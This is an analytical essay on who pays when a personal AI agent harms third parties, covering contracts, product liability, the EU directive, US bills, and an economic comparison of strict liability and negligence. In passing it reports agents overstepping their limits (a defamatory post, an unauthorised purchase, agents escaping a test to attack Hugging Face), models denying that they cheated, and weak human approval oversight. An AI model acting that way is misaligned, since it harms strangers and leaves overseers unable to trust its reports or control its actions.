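The rival ticket seller can sue Dana, the developer, or both over the false post. If the court orders one of them to pay everything, that one will want the other to repay part of it. How much Dana finally pays therefore depends partly on her contract with the developer, which she probably accepted without reading when she set up her agent.

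### Who pays after the rival wins

Suppose a jury puts the rival's loss at $20,000 and finds the developer 70% responsible and Dana 30%. Under joint and several liability, the rival can collect the whole $20,000 from either of them. Whoever pays more than their share can claim the excess, called contribution, from the other. Under several liability, each owes the rival only their own share.

The two rules give the same result as long as both defendants can pay. They differ when one has no money or is out of reach:

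| Who can pay | Joint and several liability | Several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Developer pays $14,000, Dana $6,000 | Developer pays $14,000, Dana $6,000 |
| Only the developer | Developer pays $20,000 | Developer pays $14,000; the rival loses $6,000 |
| Only Dana | Dana pays $20,000 | Dana pays $6,000; the rival loses $14,000 |

Some American states use one rule, some use the other, and some mix the two. In California, defendants in personal injury and property damage cases are jointly liable for financial losses such as medical bills, but each owes only their own share of the compensation for pain and suffering.

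Joint liability protects the victim, who did nothing wrong, from the risk that one defendant is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the damages. With personal agents, the owner will often be the one who can't pay, so in practice the developer would cover its customers' shares. The third row is the exception, because a private owner who was 30% at fault could owe everything if the developer is a volunteer overseas who gave the software away.

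Contribution follows fault unless a contract provides otherwise. A company that gives an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's liability, can end up paying for harm that was mostly the other side's fault.

### What the agents' terms say about blame

Developers write their terms so that responsibility stays with the user. In 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms distinguished what its model writes from what it does, and made users responsible for "all Actions" as well as for what they type. OpenAI's terms of use that year made users "responsible for Content", which included the model's output and so would have covered a post that an agent drafted. OpenClaw's standard open-source licence supplies the software "as is" and excludes its authors' liability for any claim or damages. Companies often revise such documents, and the relevant version is the one that applied to the agent when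 it acted.

Both companies also capped what a user could recover from them. OpenAI's limit was the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's was similar but used six months of payments. If Dana paid $20 a month, she could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. If the rival collected the full $20,000 from her and a court applied OpenAI's cap to her contribution claim, she would bear $19,760, although the jury had found her only 30% responsible.

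The terms don't bind the rival, who never accepted them and can still sue the developer for the full amount. The cap matters only if Dana has already had to bear the loss and tries to recover it from the developer. Whom the rival sues first may therefore matter more to her than how the jury divides responsibility. Her best move is to bring the developer into the same lawsuit, but OpenAI's terms sent most disputes with American users to arbitration, so she might have to face the rival in court and the developer in arbitration.

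OpenAI's terms required an indemnity from organisations but not from private individuals. If Dana ran an events company and the rival sued OpenAI, OpenAI could ask the company to cover OpenAI's costs. Larger customers can negotiate these terms. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects many of the early disputes over agents to be between businesses and AI vendors. It expects businesses to ask for indemnities against unauthorised conduct by the agent, and vendors to insist on human oversight as a condition. It adds that these agreements do not bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may be sceptical of a disclaimer by the party that designed or controlled the agent.

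Legislators could restrict such clauses directly. A model state law from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would void business-to-business contracts that shift a leading AI developer's liability onto others. The developer could still claim a fair contribution from other companies, because each company's share would depend on how much it had contributed to the harm.

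### Suing the developer over a defective product

Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product even if they bought nothing from the maker. American courts recognise three kinds of defect: manufacturing defects, defective designs and inadequate warnings. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one particular item, so this kind rarely applies to software, whose copies are identical.

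In many states, a claimant must prove a design defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a claimant might point to missing guardrails, the lack of human approval for high-stakes actions, or a failure to test for foreseeable misuse. The rival's simplest proposal would be to have the agent pause before publishing anything about a named person or business. This would be inexpensive and wouldn't interfere with most errands.

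Comparisons between models are more useful as evidence against a developer than against Dana. The wide gap between the best and worst models in Gray Swan's cheating test suggests that a safer design exists. The developer can answer that a competitor's training methods are secret, that the test did not cover false accusations, and that its own model is better at something else.

A developer must also warn of risks it knew or should have known about, unless they are obvious. Dana probably would not learn from the warning "Agents can make mistakes" that an agent sent to buy tickets might accuse somebody of fraud. A specific warning would help the developer and make Dana look more careless if she ignored it. But the rival never sees the warning, so it protects strangers only if it changes how owners behave.

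Product liability law developed around physical goods, and American courts have not agreed on whether software counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be one if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do. The Future of Life Institute's model law, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), says that courts have treated software inconsistently since then.

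In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued over a chatbot after her teenage son's suicide. The website AI Standard of Care quotes Judge Anne Conway's 2025 ruling that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She let the design claim go ahead, and the companies later agreed to settle. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* treats the case as part of a trend, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

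Conway's distinction would affect how the rival pleads its case. A complaint about the false sentence concerns expression, whereas a complaint that the agent published it without asking concerns the app. Lawyers also plead in the alternative. *Emerging Legal Challenges*, on the legal news site JD Supra, describes another suit over a teenager's death in which the parents alleged a design defect and a failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The negligence claims do not depend on software being a product.

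The type of harm is a larger obstacle for Dana's rival than the definition of a product. Strict product liability generally covers physical injury and damage to property other than the product itself, and the leading chatbot cases involve deaths. An owner's wasted $580 and a competitor's lost sales are both financial losses. To sue the developer today, the rival would need a claim that covers damage to reputation, such as defamation.

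### The European Union's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems and programs that people use over the internet, as a product. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court can take into account its ability to learn after its release. The court must presume a defect if the company being sued refuses to disclose relevant evidence, and may do so if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. That should help people suing over language models, whose workings even their makers struggle to explain. The maker remains responsible for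 defects that arise from its own updates, and cannot avoid liability through its terms of use.

The directive has a narrower idea of damage than of products:

| Type of loss | Covered? | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes | The agent switches off a frail neighbour's heating |
| Private property | Yes | The neighbour's pipes freeze and burst |
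| Data not used for professional purposes | Yes | The agent deletes a cousin's photographs from a shared folder |
| Data used at work | No | The agent deletes another team's project file |
| Purely financial loss | No | Dana's tickets for the wrong night |
| Losses of a company | No | The rival's lost sales, if it is a company |
| Breach of privacy or discrimination alone | No | The agent publishes a stranger's address |

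Under national law, victims may still recover losses that the directive leaves out, usually by proving fault. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gives away an agent is not liable under it, but a company that builds the same code into a product it sells can be.

The directive makes manufacturers, importers and certain other businesses in the supply chain liable, while national law governs the liability of ordinary users. An owner's mistake does not reduce what the company owes the victim. If the cousin's photographs were lost partly because of a defect and partly because the owner typed a careless instruction, the cousin can recover the whole covered loss from the company, which may then claim against the owner under national rules. Where several companies are liable, such as the model's maker and the agent's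 maker, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

### California's bar on blaming the machine

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops Dana from defending herself by blaming the agent's autonomy, but it does not specify who should pay. *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill before it passed, raises the same worry about foreseeability as Mukherjee and Chang.

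The law applies to anyone who "used" the AI and isn't limited to businesses or professionals, so on its ordinary meaning it covers Dana as well as the developer. Neither can blame the agent, but each can still blame the other, because the law allows evidence of other people's fault. The dispute will therefore probably be about how to divide responsibility rather than whether anyone is responsible. Dana can also still argue that nobody could have foreseen the post, and a competent lawyer will use that argument to bring back most of the excuse that the agent was to blame.

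### Four bills in Congress

Federal proposals go much further than AB 316, but none has become law. The table sets them beside it.

| Measure | Whom it charges | Standard | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 (California) | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | None of its own; it bars a defence | In force |
| AI LEAD Act, S. 2937 | Developers, and deployers in limited cases | Reasonable care in design and warnings, broken promises about the product, and strict liability for dangerous defects | In the Senate Judiciary Committee |
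| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | For developers, reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills | Introduced in the Senate |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Liable even if they took reasonable care | Discussion draft |
| AI AGENT Act, S. 5051 | Companies that provide consumer agents | Care and loyalty towards the user | In the Senate Commerce Committee |

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is the only one with detailed rules on dividing liability. It classifies AI systems as products and counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm, so the rival could sue the developer over the post. Its definition of a product's design includes unexpected behaviours, which would make it hard for a developer to argue that nobody designed the agent to defame people. The claimant has to show a reasonable alternative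 design unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not define that phrase.

Under the bill, Dana would be a deployer, a term that includes people who use AI for personal purposes. A deployer is liable as a developer only if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it contrary to its intended use. Dana does neither by sending a shopping agent to buy tickets, so if the developer is in the case and can pay, the judge must dismiss Dana from the case if Dana asks.

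The owner is much worse off if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, because she can then owe whatever the developer would have owed, including damages for a design she had no part in. The bill lets her recover the money from the developer, but in these cases the developer cannot or will not pay. The rule makes some sense for a company that chose a cheap foreign supplier, but it also puts the heaviest liability on people running free software at home, who are least able to bear it.

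Under the bill, the owner in the matplotlib case might oddly escape liability, while an innocent user of an insolvent company's agent would not. OpenClaw is meant to run with a personality file, so writing one is probably not a substantial modification, and telling an agent to answer critics without asking first is hardly contrary to its intended use. The victim could still sue under state law, which the bill displaces only where the two conflict.

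Two other passages need redrafting. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who "owns" an AI system for personal use, which could include someone who owns a copy of the software. And when both sides are at fault, each is jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally means liability for the whole, so this passage appears to describe several liability instead.

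The bill would clearly bar a developer from using its terms to waive rights, restrict where a user may sue, or unreasonably limit liability for harm the bill covers. Dana could then challenge both the $240 cap on the claim and the arbitration clause.

Under Hawley's second bill, written with Senator Chris Murphy, both operators and developers of agents would face criminal and civil liability for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Existing hacking law requires prosecutors to show that somebody intended a particular intrusion, but under this bill they could instead examine the developer's safeguards. The bill would not cover Dana's false post, and it would matter to private owners mainly if their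 agents hacked into a system.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act), is the hardest on developers. Targeted News Service carried her announcement of it on 7 October 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it aims to make it easier for third parties to sue. Stanciuc reports that the draft would make a developer pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. The rival would therefore not have to argue about safer designs, and the developer would have a strong reason to argue instead that the owner's instruction caused the harm.

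Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would protect the owner rather than strangers. Its main purpose is to make large platforms admit third-party agents. In exchange, the agents and their providers would owe users duties that no contract could waive. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, his office's summary of the June draft, says an agent must follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, avoid causing the user foreseeable harm, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It must also keep real-time records and give them to the user.

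Buying the Friday tickets would clearly breach Dana's directions, and she would have the records to prove it. But the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the duties, so she would not necessarily get her $580 back. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not say when an agent can bind its user, or how to divide a loss between consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an authenticated agent goes beyond its instructions. Under the June summary, the Commission would later develop proposals to address harm to businesses from an agent's fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake".

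*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, which could put AB 316 at risk. According to PYMNTS, a bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis would protect developers when licensed professionals use their tools, provided the developer publishes key design information. The theory is that a doctor or engineer who has read the specifications can judge the output. This reasoning does not extend to Dana, because concertgoers cannot make that judgment.

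Few of these bills are likely to pass soon. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated in August, shows only one enacted AI law, on sexual images published without consent. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reported in September that AI bills had made little progress in this Congress.

### Lawsuits instead of rules

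The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, takes the same view, and President Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but it did not specify the penalty for failing to do so.

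Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that legal experts doubt existing cybersecurity and product liability law is strong enough. There are few precedents on who owes damages when an agent goes rogue or how careful a developer must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her it is also unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they tell models to do.

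There is a good argument for the administration's approach. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial reason for companies to look for risks and build protections before a release, and people can already sue under existing law. But a company can respond to a threat of liability only if it can predict roughly what a court will do. Bessent's principle is also broader than the law he relies on, because American law does not make creators liable for everything they build. The CLAIM Act comes close to doing so for agents, but it is a draft by a Democrat.

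California is now testing the existing law in a suit it filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated test and attacked the platform. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The court has not ruled on the allegations.

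OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of those agents, so the case will not show how to divide a loss between a developer and a private owner. It could establish how specific a foreseeable risk has to be, which would matter to Dana too. It may also be an early test of AB 316. OpenAI may argue that the law does not apply, because it concerns harm "to the plaintiff" and the plaintiff is the state, not the company the agents broke into.

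### The case for charging each of them

The first reason for holding the developer responsible is its control over the agent. The developer trains the model, decides whether the agent pauses before it publishes, and can correct a fault for every customer at once. It also sees failures across many users, whereas Dana sees only those of one agent. It can usually pay damages, and it can spread the cost through its prices. Pearson (2026) even proposes shielding end users from negligence claims altogether, because AI models are too complex and change too quickly for users to judge.

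Complete immunity would protect owners too much. An owner doesn't need to understand neural networks to see that an agent can buy tickets without access to a blog, or to stop an agent after somebody complains. Immunity would also give owners little reason to write careful instructions.

The case for holding the owner responsible is that the owner picks the task, connects the accounts and knows what is at stake, while the developer may not know that the injured party exists. A developer held responsible for every task might start reading its customers' messages to protect itself, or forbid anything unusual. Some owners also have no developer to share responsibility with, because they run free software with an open model that they have altered themselves.

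Holding the owner and the developer each responsible for their own decisions is fairer than blaming only one, and it is workable in most cases. The developer is responsible for not building in a pause before publication, and Dana is responsible for leaving the post up after a complaint. Responsibility for the instruction "Do what it takes" is harder to assign, because the words were harmless with a cautious model and dangerous with a reckless one. The developer should probably bear more of that loss, since it could test how its model responds to a pushy instruction and Dana could not.

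Responsibility can be divided by fault only if the owner or the developer was at fault. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care in using agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. If a careful developer sells a careful owner an agent that defames a stranger anyway, neither is at fault, and under a negligence rule the stranger bears the whole loss.

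## Strict liability and negligence compared by their incentives

Strict liability would make the owner or the developer pay even when neither was careless. The choice between strict liability and negligence is partly about fairness, but it also affects what owners and developers do before anything goes wrong.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1980), gives the standard comparison of these effects. Shavell adds up what people gain from an activity, subtracts the cost of their precautions and of the accidents that still happen, and prefers the rule that leaves the largest total. He assumes that courts cost nothing to run and that people are indifferent to risk, and he does not consider who deserves to bear a loss.

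The analysis separates care from activity level. Care is what people do to make an activity safer, such as driving slowly or reading an agent's post before it goes out. Activity level is how much of the activity they do, such as how many miles they drive or how many errands they give an agent.

The best level of care minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. If spending x on care leaves a probability p(x) of harm H, the expected harm is p(x)H and the total to minimise is x + p(x)H. More care is worthwhile as long as another dollar spent on it prevents more than a dollar of expected harm.

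### An invented example

Suppose Dana's agent might commit one unlawful act a year, such as a false accusation that drives away a small firm's customers, and that the act would cost the firm $50,000. The example and its numbers are invented.

| What Dana does | Cost to her, mostly in time | Chance of the act | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 2% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Confirms each payment and post | $200 | 0.5% | $250 | $450 |
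| Reviews everything | $1,200 | 0.1% | $50 | $1,250 |

Confirming payments and posts is best. Reviewing everything would prevent another $200 of expected harm but would cost another $1,000.

Both rules lead Dana to confirm if she knows these figures and could pay the full $50,000. Under strict liability, she pays for both supervision and harm, so she chooses confirmation, which has the lowest total at $450. Under negligence, if courts treat confirmation as reasonable care, she spends $200 and owes nothing when she confirms, but faces $1,000 in expected damages if she does nothing.

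The negligence result depends on courts setting the right standard of care. If they required owners to review everything, Dana would do better to confirm, be found negligent and pay for the harm, at an expected cost of $450, than to spend $1,200 on full review. An excessive standard would therefore work like strict liability. If courts required no supervision, she would do nothing, and strangers would bear the whole $1,000.

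### Whether to use the agent at all

Now suppose the agent is worth $400 a year to Dana, before the cost of supervising it. Under strict liability, using it costs her $450, so she gives it up. Under negligence it costs her only $200, so she keeps it and is $200 better off. Strangers bear the remaining $250 of expected harm, so her use of the agent produces a net loss of $50 a year.

Shavell makes the same point about driving. A careful driver who is not liable for accidents will go out on a whim, ignoring the risk each extra mile poses to pedestrians. Courts could in theory treat excessive driving as negligent, but Shavell doubts that they could decide how many miles a person ought to drive. It would be equally hard for them to decide how much a person should use an agent. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, average 20 hours a week with it, and a judge would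 have no sensible basis for ruling that 15 would have been reasonable.

This argument for strict liability assumes that only the injurer can reduce the risk. Shavell proves that if victims can reduce it too, no rule based on the loss and each side's care can get both sides' activity levels right, because that would require the injurer and the victim each to bear the whole loss.

The firm that Dana's agent accuses can do little to prevent the accusation. A ticket seller, by contrast, can refuse to deal with agents or ask owners to approve large orders. Strict liability is therefore easier to justify for harm to strangers than for harm to merchants. Merchants who ignored an obvious precaution should lose some or all of their claim.

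Shavell uses similar reasoning to explain why the law has long imposed strict liability for wild animals and explosives. In those cases, the injurer is doing something unusual and risky while the victim is living a normal life. The people whom personal agents injure are usually living normal lives too, but using an agent is also becoming an ordinary activity.

### Owners who cannot pay

Many owners could not pay $50,000. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that a person with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as though it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. Such a person has too little reason to take care or to avoid risky activities.

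Let A be the value of what a court could take from Dana, and suppose it is less than $50,000. Her choices become:

- Under strict liability, doing nothing costs her 0.02A in expected damages, and confirming costs 200 + 0.005A. Confirming is cheaper only if 0.015A is more than 200, so A must be above about $13,333.
- Under negligence, doing nothing still costs her 0.02A, but confirming costs a flat $200 because it frees her from liability. She confirms if 0.02A is more than 200, so A must be above $10,000.

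Negligence has the lower threshold because confirmation removes all of her liability. Under strict liability it removes only three-quarters.

Low assets also weaken strict liability's advantage in controlling activity levels. If Dana confirms, she gives up an agent worth $400 only when 200 + 0.005A is more than 400, so she must have more than $40,000 to lose. The table shows what she does at each level of assets and the combined gain or loss to her and strangers.

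| Dana's assets | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Below $10,000 | Uses the agent unsupervised: $600 loss | Uses the agent unsupervised: $600 loss |
| $10,000 to $13,333 | Uses the agent unsupervised: $600 loss | Confirms: $50 loss |
| $13,333 to $40,000 | Confirms: $50 loss | Confirms: $50 loss |
| Above $40,000 | Gives up the agent: no loss | Confirms: $50 loss |

In this example, strict liability saves $50 per wealthy owner, and negligence saves $550 per owner in a narrow band of modest wealth. Strict liability would save more in total only if wealthy owners outnumbered owners in that band by more than eleven to one. Neither rule changes how the poorest owners behave, and their agents cause the most harm. A legal cap on damages would affect incentives much as low assets do.

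Shavell treats care as effort that doesn't reduce a person's wealth. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) finds that if care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. A claimant can't take money that Dana has already spent on supervision. The effect is small here because supervision costs only $200, a small part of her assets. It lowers the strict liability threshold to about $13,267, which is still above the negligence threshold.

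*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence for the effect of limited assets from studies of environmental liability, and notes that large firms, as well as individuals, can be judgment-proof. Nobody has comparable evidence about owners of personal agents.

An owner whom the victim cannot find has the same weak incentives as one who cannot pay. If Dana has plenty of money but victims can trace the agent to her only a quarter of the time, doing nothing costs her $250 in expected damages. Confirming costs $262.50 under strict liability and $200 under negligence, so she confirms only under negligence. No one has yet publicly identified the owner in the matplotlib case.

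*How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that an owner may be dead or outside the court's jurisdiction, and argues that the law will also need a way to hold agents themselves accountable. That would require agents to have stable identities and goals, and it is not obvious that a program people can copy or reset at will has them.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the general version of this result. If the people who deploy agents bear only a share of the harm, they check the agents' work too little, and as their share shrinks towards zero, they stop checking altogether.

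Shavell's suggested remedies include compulsory insurance, direct safety regulation, criminal penalties, and extending liability to someone else who has assets and can influence the injurer's conduct. For a personal agent, the developer is the obvious candidate.

### A fix that only the developer can make

Suppose the developer could improve the agent at a cost of $100 per user, and that this would cut the chance of harm from 0.5% to 0.1% for owners who confirm. The fix would be worthwhile because it would prevent $200 of expected harm per user. It would also make the agent worth using for Dana, since supervision, the fix and the remaining expected harm would together cost $350 a year, less than the $400 the agent is worth to her.

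A developer who never pays for harm has no direct reason to make this fix. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's reasoning to the whole chain of companies behind an agent and concludes that any party not exposed to liability will invest too little in safety. It adds that the person who approves the last step is currently exposed, while the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not.

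Buyers could instead give the developer a reason to make the fix. If Dana is strictly liable and can pay in full, the fix saves her $200 a year in expected damages, so she would pay up to $200 extra for an agent that had it. The developer could charge her $150 and make a profit. But this works only if she knows about the risk, believes the fix works, and has enough assets. If she can't pay in full, the fix saves her only 0.004A a year, where A is her assets, so she would pay $100 for it only if she had more than $25,000.

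Under negligence, the developer has no market incentive to make the fix, even if Dana is rich and well informed. She already avoids liability by confirming, so the fix is worth nothing to her. It would benefit strangers, who are not the developer's customers. This is a serious objection to making owners liable for negligence without also making developers liable.

A contract could also correct the problem if the developer promised to cover its customers' damages. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over its AI's output. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) suggests that such a promise can commit a company to invest more in avoiding the problem. But the large AI companies' consumer terms have mostly left users responsible and capped what they can recover. The Future of Life Institute complains that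 contracts between businesses similarly pass liability to companies with little ability to test the models they build on.

Strict liability would give the developer a direct reason to make the fix, because for each owner who confirms it would expect to pay $250 a year without the fix and $150 with it, including the cost of the fix. But Dana would then have no financial reason to confirm anything, unless the developer built an agent that would not pay or post without her approval.

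### How closely users supervise their agents

All of these results assume that confirmation works. In the example it prevents three-quarters of the harm. The best measurements come from Anthropic and mostly concern Claude Code, which can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but a person who interrupts 9% of turns may still miss the harmful one, particularly if the act takes only a second.

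Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that its business customers and other developers had built on its models. About 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. A human appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

Those averages are of limited use for personal agents. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see safeguards elsewhere in its customers' systems. Nearly half of the actions were also software engineering, where people can undo most mistakes. Payments and public accusations are harder to undo.

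A later experiment tested whether people notice what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do a coding task and replaced one ordinary request with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

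If confirmation caught only 13.6% of harmful acts in the example, it would prevent $136 of expected harm and cost $200. The total would be $1,064, slightly worse than with no supervision, so a court that required confirmation would be requiring a wasteful step. If the automated check still caught 89% of harmful acts in the example, it would leave $110 of expected harm, and it would be better than the original example's confirmation step if it cost less than $340 a year.

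Dana would probably do better than the testers. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a line of code is harder to judge than a request to publish a named accusation. She would also see a few requests a month rather than dozens in an afternoon. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its individual requests, which suggests that people do read when the question is worth reading. Anthropic also published the experiment to explain why it was making the automated check the default.

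The owner also depends on the developer to make the agent ask for confirmation, and even a careful owner can do little if it fails to ask. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs in February 2025, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before irreversible actions. The journalist had logged it into a grocery account but had never authorised it to buy anything by itself.

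### What a court can find out

Under negligence, a court has to judge how careful the owner or developer was. It can see from a log that Dana pressed "approve", but not whether she read the post. If pressing the button counts as reasonable care, she will press it without reading. Under strict liability, she is liable however careful she looks, so she has a reason to find a precaution that works, such as an agent with a good automated check.

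Juries may also misjudge care when software is involved. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) analyses 389 responses from mock jurors about harms involving generative AI. In 97, the juror put some of the legal fault on the AI system. When jurors reassigned that fault, some of it went to the victim or the user, even after the researchers allowed for a proportional redistribution. If real juries do the same, an owner who took reasonable care might still have to pay, and a blameless victim might recover less. The negligence rule would then lose its main advantage for owners of modest means, the certainty that confirming frees them from liability.

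Agents can also conceal what they did. When the UK AI Security Institute caught leading models cheating, most of them denied it. A court that relied on an agent's account could decide that the owner or developer had been careful because the relevant failure was missing from the record.

*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of how the person and the AI worked together is unavailable, but that missing evidence should not count as neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logs. That seems right, and a court could apply it without changing the basic rule, by drawing an adverse inference against a company that chose not to keep logs.

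*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) presents a model in which the best rule depends on what the record can show. That rule can be no liability, strict liability, negligence or a safe harbour that protects anyone who follows set precautions. Chan also points out that developers can design the record on which their future liability depends. For example, a developer could make its agent ask for approval constantly, which would produce thousands of recorded approvals to show a judge but very little evidence of safety.

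In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes keeping negligence but making it easier to prove. When a model does something that would be seriously wrongful if a person did it, courts could borrow a product liability doctrine that treats the malfunction itself as evidence for the claim. Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care in such cases to financial and emotional injury, which could help a firm that an agent has falsely accused.

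### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil made the best-known argument for holding AI developers strictly liable in a 2024 article on catastrophic risk. He starts from the fact that developers receive much of the benefit of a powerful system while other people bear much of the risk. A negligence claim usually concerns a particular precaution the developer failed to take. But nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a developer can take every known precaution and still impose a large risk. Weil would treat developing such systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, so that developers would have to consider the whole risk when deciding whether to release a model.

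According to Shavell's analysis, firms under negligence will pay too little attention to anything that courts leave out of the standard of care, such as research into safety technology or the firm's activity level. A court can ask why a developer left out a known $100 fix, but it can hardly say how many researchers the developer should have hired to discover it. A strictly liable developer would want to discover the fix without a court order, because each user who confirms would cost it $100 a year less.

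To answer the objection that even a rich developer could not pay for a catastrophe, Weil also proposes punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident reveals the risk of one. In Chen's economic model of AI products that harm third parties, making developers pay more than the actual harm in ordinary cases can discourage them from giving products too much autonomy, and can benefit society even if it reduces research. For extreme risks, direct regulation can work better in the model.

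Weil's argument concerns developers and catastrophic risk, so it does not justify strict liability for Dana. She cannot do safety research, and her agent's false post is a serious harm to one firm, not a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute has drafted a model bill with a similar focus, which would make the developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. The bill's definition of harm would exclude everything that has happened to Dana.

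Only the part of the argument about research and release decisions applies to ordinary personal agents. Developers decide how much autonomy to give millions of agents at once, and courts are poorly placed to review that decision in cases about individual false posts.

### The case for negligence

The usual argument against strict liability is that it discourages innovation. A developer or owner who pays for all the harm an agent does will develop or use it too little if some of its benefits go to other people. Suppose Dana's errands also bring ticket sellers $100 a year in profit. The agent is then worth $500 overall and costs $450, but it is worth only $400 to Dana. Under strict liability she would give it up, even though using it would produce a net gain of $50.

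This can happen, but it is an odd reason to leave the loss with the victims. A government that wants more people to use agents can subsidise them openly. Negligence would make the firms that agents defame fund that subsidy. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, also argues that under some conditions, businesses have stronger incentives for safety innovation if they must pay for the harm their AI systems cause regardless of fault than they do under negligence. Logue does not extend this argument to financial and legal AI, where existing duties of care and loyalty should govern bad advice. An agent that manages its owner's money might fall under this exception.

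The argument from ignorance is stronger for private owners. Strict liability gives Dana the right incentives only if she knows the risk. If she believes that an unsupervised agent has a 0.3% chance of causing the harm, when the true chance is 2%, she expects to pay $150 a year in damages and will not spend $200 on confirmation. Making her pay afterwards would compensate the victim but would not have prevented the harm. Pearson imagines an elderly blogger who posts a false and scandalous story invented by an AI tool, and who then faces defamation suits over a technology that few people understand. Fear of such suits could put people off useful tools.

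Dean Ball raises a similar worry in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He asks whether individuals and small firms without expertise should bear risks they could not foresee, such as a prompt injection that makes their agent harm a third party.

Negligence already gives ignorant owners some protection, because a court asks what a reasonable person in their position would have known. Pearson's shield would also excuse careless owners, but not those who were reckless or meant harm. In the example, Dana would then have no reason to confirm, and the expected harm would rise to $1,000 unless somebody else acted. Pearson expects companies to filter out careless uses, but they will do so reliably only if they have to pay when the filter fails.

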